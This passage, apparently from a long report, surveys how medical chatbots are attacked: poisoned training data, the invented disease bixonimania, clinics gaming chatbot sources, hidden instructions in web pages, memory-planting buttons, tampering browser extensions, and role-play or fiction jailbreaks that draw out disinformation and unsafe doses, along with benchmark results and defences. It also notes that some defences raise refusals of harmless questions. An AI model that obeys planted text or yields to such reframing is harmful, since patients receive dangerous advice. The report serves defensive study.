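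Alber and colleagues found that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not detect which models had been poisoned, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work. A developer could therefore poison a model by accident, run the usual tests and release it.

The team also estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100. This keeps the proportion of false text at 0.001%, or 20 million tokens, with 500 tokens per article. Nobody ran this attack, and the estimate assumes that a larger model is as sensitive to the same proportion of false text. The cost covers only writing the articles. Alber and colleagues put their articles straight into the dataset, but articles published in a real attack would have an effect only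 if developers collected and kept them.

An attacker's false claims also add to the many that already exist. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, half the answers that five popular chatbots gave to evidence-based health questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, with no attacker involved. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that about 46,000 documents in Dolma, a public training collection, support a link between vaccines and autism, 31% of the relevant total. It estimates that about 120 documents, or 6%, support treating autism with MMS, a bleach sold as a remedy.

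Judging by these counts, a fixed number of planted articles would probably matter most on subjects about which little has been written. The percentages imply about 148,000 documents on vaccines and autism, and about 2,000 on MMS and autism. If someone added 2,000 false articles on each subject, the share supporting the false claim would rise from 31% to 32% for vaccines, but from 6% to 53% for MMS. This is only a rough guide, because a model's answers don't simply follow the proportion of documents on each side, but it is consistent with the COVID-19 experiment.

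A poisoned model can also affect other products. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that researchers often build clinical tools from a model that someone else has trained and shared. Their tools may inherit its faults. Someone who controls a model can also insert false information directly, without publishing it first. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, was enough to insert false biomedical facts without harming performance on other biomedical tasks. The test covered 1,025 such facts. An ordinary publisher can't do this to a company's chatbot but could alter a downloadable model and offer it to others.

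False information might also enter training through user feedback. Many chatbots let people rate answers, and developers may use the ratings to decide which kinds of answer to reinforce. Someone with enough accounts could praise false answers and mark down sound ones. This would work only if the developer trained on the ratings without discounting the suspicious accounts, and the false ratings outweighed the honest ones. Thirty fake accounts would make little difference to a flu-vaccine question with thousands of honest ratings, but they could outvote the twenty people who rated an answer about a rare disorder. Alber and colleagues poisoned documents rather than ratings, so their percentages don't show how likely this is to succeed.

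*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes instructions hidden in retrieved material as often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or take actions. A publisher who only wants a tool to repeat a false claim doesn't need hidden instructions.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye disease and called it bixonimania. She taught medical and psychology students, and wanted to show how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition online into a disease, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She chose her sources with Common Crawl in mind, a non-profit web archive that many developers use to train models.

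According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began in early 2024 by publishing two blog posts and putting two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. The papers described sore eyes and darkened eyelids in people exposed to blue light from screens. The team consulted doctors and patients about how to avoid causing harm, and included many clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation. At least one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

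Thunström had expected some filter to stop the preprints, but in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease. An attacker can easily influence such answers because almost no other page contains the word. Others followed questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids. When Thunström gave only her symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending hours in front of a screen.

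The chatbots repeated the claim within weeks. Developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it, which suggests that the early answers came from live web search. Later answers could have come from search or training.

The papers' format may have influenced the models more than their jokes did. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts that *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026 and quoted a researcher who said that models make more false statements when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. A preprint has an abstract, a methods section and references, even if the methods section admits to a hoax.

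The article from India that cited the preprints, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), reported on 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". The invented disease fitted the article's finding that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. Thunström believes that publication in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, made the condition look more real to the language models.

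*Cureus* withdrew the article sixteen months later. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the three researchers disagree with the decision. The preprint server has also removed the fake papers. After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to give correct answers, and the case is now listed in the OECD's international register of AI incidents as *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). But the publicity warned developers only about this made-up word, not the different one that the next hoax will use.

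Thunström's experiment was a demonstration, not a controlled trial, so it has no attack success rate. It also used the easiest kind of claim to plant, one that no reliable page contradicted. A false statement about measles would have had to compete with thousands of accurate pages. The case does show that an attacker can get false information through both steps, retrieval and acceptance, with four documents and no technical skill.

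### Where marketing becomes an attack

Private clinics also have a commercial reason to plant false information. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (November 2026) described a test in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. For-profit businesses that sell treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%.

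| Chatbot | Share of its links that led to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six chatbots had access to the same web, so the range from 0.8% to 53% suggests that how a company selects sources matters a great deal. The study counted links, so a low percentage doesn't mean a chatbot's answers were accurate, and a chatbot can also cite a clinic while warning against it. The researchers were concerned that the chatbots presented information as established fact, with a small link to a source that looked reputable. Many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions.

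About 200 of the for-profit links (17.3%) went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics had created pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches.

Whether any of this counts as an attack again depends on intent. A clinic that describes its prices and treatments accurately is advertising, even if it hopes chatbots will find the page. A clinic that says stem cells cure autism, knowing that the evidence doesn't support this, is spreading disinformation, with or without chatbots. The behaviour-analysis clinics are harder to classify. If the researchers are right, those clinics were manipulating search results, but their pages about stem cells might contain nothing false. The harm would come from sending worried parents to a business they weren't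 looking for.

A publisher can reasonably be called an attacker if it knowingly makes a false or misleading health claim and designs the page to get an automated system to repeat it. By that standard, some of the stem cell clinics may be attackers and the behaviour-analysis clinics probably aren't, though a regulator would need internal emails or similar evidence to be sure. Chatbot companies can label a source as a seller, or give it less weight, without deciding whether its owner believes the claim.

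The test of marginal risk also applies, because parents could find the same clinics through an ordinary search engine, where clinics have paid for prominence for years. The chatbot may add harm by restating a clinic's claim in confident prose, without the sales pitch that would have made a reader cautious. The link count can't show how often that happens or whether anyone booked a treatment as a result.

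### Detecting and outvoting planted claims

Pan and colleagues tested several defences on the general questions. The first was a classifier meant to detect machine-written passages before they reached the model. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine passage, so 50% is no better than guessing. It scored 91–99.7% when trained on fakes of the same kind, but only 51–65% when trained on other machine-written text. An operator rarely knows which model an attacker will use, so the lower scores are more realistic. Detecting machine-written text is also a poor way to find false information, because many accurate health pages now contain AI-written text and people can write false ones by hand.

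Warning the model took fewer resources but did little. The team told GPT-3.5 that some passages might mislead it, and averaged the results over five wordings of the warning. Accuracy rose by 8% against one kind of fake, fell by 7% against another and didn't change against the third. The warning gave the model no way to tell which passages were false. Retrieving more passages to dilute the fakes didn't help either, apparently because the models relied on the few that best matched the question, and planted passages are written to match it.

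Voting worked better. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and picks the most common answer. A planted passage can then change only its own group's vote. With five groups of ten passages, accuracy was 11–23% higher than without the defence. This recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to planted passages, but required five model calls per question instead of one.

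In the simplest case, each of ten passages forms its own group. Suppose a patient asks whether a supplement is safe during pregnancy, and the attacker has got three pages into the top ten. If the other seven are sound and answer the question, the attacker loses the vote seven to three. Had the model read all ten pages together, it might have given the attacker's answer, because it could have relied on whichever page addressed the question most directly.

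| The ten retrieved pages | False votes | Sound votes | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 planted, 7 sound | 3 | 7 | Sound |
| 3 planted, 2 sound, 5 that don't answer the question | 3 | 2 | False |
| 1 planted, 9 that don't answer the question | 1 | 0 | False |

When sound pages are plentiful, the attacker needs six of the ten places to win. At Pan and colleagues' prices, writing six documents would cost less than 25 cents, so the main difficulty is getting all six into the top ten. When there are no sound pages on the subject, any planted page wins. Sound pages can also split the vote. If seven of them give four slightly different waiting times before a second dose, three planted pages that all give the same dangerous one may be the largest group.

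An operator can partly fix this by requiring a minimum number of votes. If the system answers only when three sources agree, and otherwise says that it found too little reliable information, one planted page no longer succeeds. But the system will also refuse some honest questions about rare diseases, whose patients may have few other places to get answers. The attacker could also plant three pages, so the operator should count pages from the same owner as one source.

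Bixonimania would be a hard case even for that rule. The two blog posts and two preprints all came from one team, so a careful system might count them once. The *Cureus* article was written by different people at a different institution and published in a peer-reviewed journal, so it would look like independent support, even though it had taken the claim from the hoax. To catch this, a system would have to trace where each source got its information, which is much harder than counting sources.

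Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their system flags medical statements that don't match the graph. NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. It can run on ordinary consumer hardware with any model. Because it checks the finished answer, it could in principle catch a false claim whether the model learned it in training or retrieved it while answering.

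At that rate, 81 of every 1,000 harmful items would still get through. The figure also doesn't show how many sound answers the system flags by mistake, which an operator would need to know before using it to block anything. A graph should have no entry for bixonimania and so could expose it, but it may also lack a treatment that regulators approved last month. It also isn't much use against the plausible errors in Yang and colleagues' attack, because a table of general medical facts can't settle whether a shadow on one patient's X-ray is serious. The clinic links would probably pass as well, since a chatbot can write an accurate sentence about stem cell research and attach a link to someone who sells an unproven treatment.

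## Can a third party take control of someone's health assistant?

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow rather than false claims for it to accept as true. For example, a clinic might hide text in its web page that tells assistants to recommend the clinic to anyone with stomach pain. A patient who asks about stomach pain from her weight-loss injection would never see the text that shaped the answer.

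Medical researchers often use the term more loosely, for any text that an attacker inserts to change an answer, including a forged guideline that contains no instructions for the assistant.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Most software can keep commands and data apart. A clinic's booking system, for example, can send a patient's name to its database as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. This method stops SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that developers may therefore never fully fix the problem. The article compares the model to a confusable deputy,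 a helper whom an outsider can trick into using its powers.

Developers try to create the missing boundary with labels that mark each stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user or an outside source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels. They placed identical passages of web text inside different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

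The team then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included a model's reasoning. On average, it rated the reasoning passages 85% likely to be the model's reasoning when the labels were correct and 83% when there were no labels. The figure was still 85% when the team relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

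A model can therefore treat hidden text on a web page as if it had the user's authority when the text reads like something a user would write. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise familiar attacks, which helps little when an attacker uses different wording.

Researchers disagree about whether this vulnerability is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible, but only for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a design that represents them differently by rotating the numerical representation of every token in the data. The word "stop" in a web page then has a different representation from "stop" in an instruction. Models built this way separated instructions from data better,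 even without special safety training.

Keeping instructions perfectly separate from data would not prevent every attack because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, false data can mislead even a system that follows no outside instructions. A health assistant could ignore every hidden command and still recommend a dangerous dose from a forged guideline.

### Retrieved pages

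In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models through instructions hidden in emails, documents and other outside material. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with at least one success against every model, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from the security firm Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, a page with hidden instructions as effective as the average attempt would hijack about 50 of every 10,000 assistants that read it.

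Later models resist these attacks better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tried. In a separate test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Success rates also depend on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that one attack never worked on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

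Tests like these usually count forbidden actions, such as sending a file to a stranger, but a health assistant can do harm with an answer alone. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) measures this harm with a benchmark of 9,697 medical items. Of these, 644 have an attack in the user's question and 582 have one in a retrieved document. The rest test how a model handles harmless or ambiguous questions. An AI judge rates the clinical harm in each answer from 0 to 4. A score of 2 or more counts as a successful attack, and 3 or more as severe harm.

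The table gives results for four of the 13 models, with no defence.

| Model | Severe harm, attack in question | Severe harm, attack in document | Any successful attack, in document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 66% | 8% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 38% | 59% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 67% | 27% | 56% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 94% | 53% | 81% |

Attacks in documents caused severe harm much less often than attacks in questions, but they succeeded more than half the time. For Qwen, the 53% success rate greatly overstates the danger to life because it includes many misleading answers that the 8% severe-harm rate leaves out.

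These rates also assume that the system has already retrieved the attacker's document, so a real attacker would succeed less often. The absolute figures are probably too high as well, because the judge returned unusable output for 27% of the answers to attacks, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted all of those as unsafe. The models are also several generations old.

### Stored memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days, they found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant lasting preferences in people's assistants.

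The usual method was a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a pre-filled message that asked it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. One of the companies was a health service that wanted assistants to treat it as a source of expertise. Suppose a man with diabetes clicks such a button on a supplement company's blog and, weeks later, asks whether he can stop taking metformin. His assistant then turns first to that company, which sells an alternative to the drug.

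All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. But they hid the request from the reader, which is manipulation even if their health advice is sound. Some may have seen the buttons as ordinary search marketing, since free tools for making them are advertised that way. Hidden requests can also help people with worse intentions, because an assistant that learns to trust a site may also trust whatever strangers post in its comments.

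The figure of 50 is the number of attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference or whether any answer changed. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The review shows that planting preferences takes little effort and that businesses want to do it, but it provides little evidence about harm to patients.

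Better separation of instructions from web pages wouldn't stop this method, because the planted request arrives as the user's own message.

### Software between the user and the model

A browser extension or other program can also change a message after the user has typed it. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) simulated this kind of attack.

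The researchers wrote 12 clinical scenarios, including diabetes, a severe cough, and nausea in pregnancy. Each dialogue had six turns: a complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. In half the dialogues, their software added an attack to the patient's message at the third turn. Some attacks used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable product sound reasonable. Others cited invented studies or guidelines to support a dangerous drug. The researchers ran every scenario three times with the attack and three times without it on each of three small commercial models, for a total of 216 dialogues.

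| Model | Unsafe advice at fourth turn | Still present at sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All attacked dialogues | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an attack, the models gave unsafe advice at the fourth turn in 4 of 108 dialogues. The persistence figure is less clear for opioids, because the models gave unsuitable opioid advice at the sixth turn in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues but also in 10 of 36 dialogues without an attack.

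Claude 3 Haiku accounted for all six failed attacks. It refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all three dialogues about nausea in pregnancy, and it refused to recommend opioids for a cough in three others. The article reports 33 successes in 36 dialogues (91.7%) for the most dangerous scenarios, but it seems to have swapped two rows. Its scenario table lists five scenarios in that group, which makes 45 dialogues. With three refusals, the attacks succeeded in 42 of them (93.3%).

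In October 2025, the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time adding the attack to the patient's first message. It succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack. The rates are uncertain because there were so few runs, and even five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 48%.

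#### What else could this attacker do?

The attack on the flagship models assumes that malicious code is already running in the patient's browser, which is possible. Security Affairs' *Man-in-the-Prompt* describes how the security company LayerX demonstrated that a browser extension could read or rewrite a message to ChatGPT or Gemini without the user noticing. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 18 high-risk extensions that posed as AI tools. One intercepted ChatGPT prompts, another stole passwords, and a third let a remote operator act inside accounts where the victim was logged in. In March 2026, Microsoft reported on fake AI assistants with about 900,000 installations that collected people's chat histories. None of these reports describes anyone altering medical advice.

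An attacker with this much access has little need for prompt injection. He could read the patient's test results, take over her email, or change the words on her screen so that even a perfectly robust model appears to recommend thalidomide. Prompt injection might still be useful to him because the model could defend the false advice when she asks follow-up questions, but he could get the same result by passing her questions to his own model. Prompt injection therefore adds little to the risk from this attacker, and a more robust model would remove only one of his options.

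The study is more informative about the models than about browser security. It tested whether a model would keep to sound medical judgement when a message contained false evidence, not whether it could identify the message's source, since a model can't tell an altered message from one the patient typed. The flagship models usually failed this test. This weakness also matters without malicious code, because a patient might copy a forged guideline into the chat in good faith.

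#### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all six in the study, and nobody appears to have published results from the same dialogues on the newer models. The closest comparison is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which added misleading context to 10,932 medical questions. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attacks changed 51.5% of answers that had been correct. False claims attributed to an authority were the most effective, succeeding 69.5% of the time.

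*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 among other models, also found that false cues reduced accuracy well below its normal level. True cues raised every model's accuracy above 88%. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making models ignore the text they are given, because the models would then also ignore genuine guidelines.

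These results suggest that progress against hidden commands doesn't automatically protect models from false medical evidence. A model such as Opus 5 may reliably refuse a command hidden in a web page to send someone's files to a stranger, yet still be persuaded by an invented expert panel.

### Do the defences work?

Many defences are meant to restore the separation between instructions and data. The operator can put markers around untrusted text, warn the model about it or repeat the real task afterwards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Other defences screen the text for signs of an attack before the model answers.

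*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) compared seven existing defences with a new one in medical multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model take on roles such as cardiologist or general practitioner and discuss a case. The tests used eight attacks and 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. Two attacks gave the model orders, and six used persuasion, such as a note citing expert consensus. The table shows how often an attack changed a correct answer to the one the attacker wanted.

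| Defence | MDAgents with Qwen | MedAgents with Qwen | MDAgents with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 21.7% | 60.9% |
| Warning to the model | 18.7% | 11.4% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the data | 25.7% | 19.5% | 55.5% |
| Markers around the data | 27.8% | 18.4% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.7% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3% | 13.4% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor (finds and removes attacks) | 15.0% | 9.9% | 23.9% |
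| Meta-SecAlign (model trained to resist) | – | – | 54.7% |
| New defence | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the agents did not consistently protect against the attack. A single Llama model gave the attacker's answer in 52.2% of cases, less often than the Llama team. Second opinions help when they are independent, but here every agent read the same planted note. Markers around the data gave MDAgents almost no protection. The detectors caught many orders but missed most of the persuasive notes, which read like ordinary clinical text. When a detector flagged a record, the system gave no answer.

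#### Checking the medical claim

The new defence relies on how the models behave, not on detecting an attacker. After a model had followed a planted note, Sakib and colleagues prompted it to check that note separately against the patient's findings, and it rejected the note 84–89% of the time.

In one example, a newborn has been exposed to HIV, and the mother has a detectable viral load. The system correctly recommends the drug zidovudine until someone adds a note saying that experts advise reassurance. The defence then works in four steps:

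1. A small model separates findings, such as the viral load, from judgements, such as the experts' advice.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model tests each judgement against the findings and general medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer. The planted note fails because a detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk.
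4. The software deletes the judgements that failed, and the system answers again. It recommends zidovudine.

The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point when there was no attack. Lee, Jun and colleagues had argued that the main defence should be blocking the injection, because false recommendations are hard to recognise afterwards. The newer results suggest the opposite for persuasive notes, since the attack is hard to recognise but a model can often detect that the claim doesn't fit the patient.

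The defence did less well on MPIB, where answers are free text. The share of harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. With Llama, severe harm fell from 10.0% to 2.1%. PromptArmor flagged none of the MPIB attacks. In these tests, the benchmark's own defences changed the share of harmful answers by at most five percentage points and sometimes increased it.

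Lee, Jang and Choi had also found that defences had mixed effects. Stronger instructions in the system prompt reduced severe harm from poisoned documents from 7.8% to 1.6% for the largest Qwen model, but raised it from 64.1% to 71.9% for MMed-Llama, a medical model. The percentages imply only 64 such test cases, so Qwen's severely harmful answers fell from five to one. For Meditron 70B, a combination of defences reduced severe harm but raised refusals of harmless questions from 16% to 34%.

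By checking claims, the defence can also delete good advice that the model can't confirm. On the hardest exam questions, adding a true expert note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. This could hurt patients with rare diseases most, since the model's own knowledge of those diseases is likely to be weakest. An attacker who saw each answer and could rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. The method also doesn't check the findings themselves, so it would miss a forged laboratory result. A two-line question to a consumer chatbot may contain too few findings to check anything against.

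#### Looking inside the model

A person who reads only the answer may be unable to spot the attack. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in hospital discharge letters that made a model leave diseases out of its summaries. They used a second model to translate the first one's internal activity into plain language, and an AI judge read the translation without seeing the letter. With one version of the attack, the judge detected the manipulation in 49 of 50 cases from the translation but in only 2 of 50 from the summary. Two physicians who reviewed a sample of answers flagged almost none of the incomplete summaries.

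The method worked less well when the attack made the model favour a particular drug. In the best-hidden version, the model recommended the drug all 50 times, and the judge caught 7 cases from the translation and none from the answer. This monitoring also requires access to the model's internal activity. A clinic that rents a model through an ordinary interface doesn't have that access, so the company running the model would have to do the monitoring.

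#### Visible memory

Users' main protection against planted preferences is a list of what the assistant has stored. Microsoft advises people to review the list, delete entries they don't recognise and check where a link leads before clicking. Copilot users can also turn memory off. Microsoft says it filters known attacks and separates users' instructions from outside content, but it gives no success rates for these measures or for the list.

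A list of saved memories helps only if people open it and can recognise a planted entry. The man with diabetes might see the supplement company among his trusted sources and assume that he had once asked for it. An assistant could help by recording the date and origin of each memory, or by asking the user before it saves one that arrived through a link. David C recommends the stricter rule that a model reading a stranger's material should have only the stranger's privileges. An assistant summarising a clinic's page could not then change its memory or open the patient's records. It could still repeat the clinic's bad advice, because a health assistant must be able to answer questions.

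## What can users and operators make a health chatbot do?

Users and operators can instruct a chatbot directly, so they don't need to plant anything for it to find. A user can get a chatbot to write a false article, but nobody else sees it until the user publishes it. Users may also seek unsafe advice for themselves, such as a dose that the developer trained the model not to give. A dishonest operator can make the chatbot give false answers directly to patients, who usually can't see the operator's instructions.

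### Users who ask for disinformation

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested six consumer chatbots with 90 prompts on six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that alkaline diets cure cancer. Thirty prompts were direct requests for the disinformation, 30 were requests to play a character, and 30 were requests presented as fiction. Each prompt began a new conversation. The researchers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer.

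| Platform (model) | Direct requests | Playing a character | Fiction | All 90 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 60% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 67% |
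| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 73% |

Gemini refused every direct request but produced disinformation for 58 of the 60 indirect ones. Someone who tested only direct requests would have concluded that it was as safe as ChatGPT and Claude.

Copilot and ChatGPT both used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, yet Copilot produced disinformation in two thirds of cases and ChatGPT in none. The difference could come from the model version, Microsoft's instructions or the filters around the model. The test can't separate these causes, but it shows that a model's name doesn't reliably predict how a product built on it will behave.

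The two perfect scores also have limits. If the prompts were independent, no successes in 90 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%, and a real attacker can keep trying. The prompts, all in English, came from a 2023 study by the same research group, so developers may have trained their models to resist similar wording.

Modi and colleagues compared their results with those of the 2023 study only for direct requests. Claude produced no disinformation in either year. ChatGPT and Bard, which Gemini later replaced, complied with some direct requests in 2023, but ChatGPT and Gemini complied with none in 2025. Copilot refused every direct request in 2023 but complied with nearly half in 2025. Safeguards can therefore weaken when a company updates its product, and a good result applies only to the version tested. The 2025 test ran from 27 to 30 November, and newer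 models have since replaced all six that were tested.

#### Repeated attempts

In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write a realistic statement supporting a misleading medical claim, with two journal references. If a model refused, they tried up to three more times, using two kinds of indirect request. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, complied in 49 of 50 cases. The most resistant system, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, complied in 35 of 50.

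These figures aren't comparable with those from the six-platform test, which used single attempts. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker with four attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The 50 cases also involved only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty, and some had no clear right answer, so a model that argued that coffee is bad for the heart had not necessarily produced disinformation. The researchers ran the tests in February and March 2025, so the models were already old when the study appeared in November 2026.

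The invented references are perhaps more worrying than the compliance rate, because a reader who sees a journal citation may not look it up. Depending on the model, 39% to 73% of references were hallucinated, although the researchers had told the models to check that they were genuine.

DeepSeek-R1 also tied for the best score on a separate test of diagnosis, with 30 of 47 cases correct. A hospital that chose a model on diagnostic accuracy alone could have picked one that wrote the disinformation every time but one. By May 2025, more than 820 Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek models. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has to supply its own filters.

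### Users who ask for unsafe advice

MedGemma is a family of medical models that Google released for developers to build on. According to Google's documentation, the models should not give exact doses or definitive diagnoses, prescribe treatments, judge whether two drugs are safe together, or tell people they can skip emergency care. Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, tested whether a small version followed these rules when a user with no technical skill reworded a question. Buskila worded each of 250 questions six ways and ran each wording three times.

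The model broke the rules in 38.0% of its 4,500 answers. The rate was 29.0% for the plain question and 53.1% for the most effective rewording, which made the request look legitimate. Simply ordering the model to answer made little difference. The subject of the question affected the rate more than the wording did.

| Prohibited behaviour | Share of answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Ruling on a drug combination | 83.2% |
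| Giving a definitive diagnosis | 54.2% |
| Giving an exact dose | 33.0% |
| Prescribing a treatment | 14.9% |
| Saying that emergency care can wait | 4.7% |

Many of these answers would not have hurt anyone. When the user asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, the model correctly replied that this was generally unsafe. This still counted as a successful attack because the model had given a verdict. Other answers were dangerous. The model invented a warfarin dose for a six-month-old, and it advised someone to stay at home after a seizure of more than five minutes because the user claimed that a doctor had already given the same advice.

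Buskila used three automated judges, and all three agreed on only 36% of the answers. The overall rate of 38.0% therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge, though the ranking of subjects and wordings was more stable. The test also covers people who aren't trying to misuse the chatbot. A frightened parent might mention advice that a doctor really gave or that she misunderstood, and the model can't distinguish her from a user who made it up.

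### Can platforms recognise the results?

A user who wants to spread disinformation still has to publish what the chatbot writes, which gives social platforms a chance to catch it. Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, compared the output of jailbroken models with false health posts on Reddit. They had GPT-3.5 write the jailbreak prompts, on topics such as the bogus remedy colloidal silver and the claim that the COVID-19 pandemic was a hoax. They refined the prompts until 109 had worked on GPT-3.5 itself, then ran each one three times on three models.

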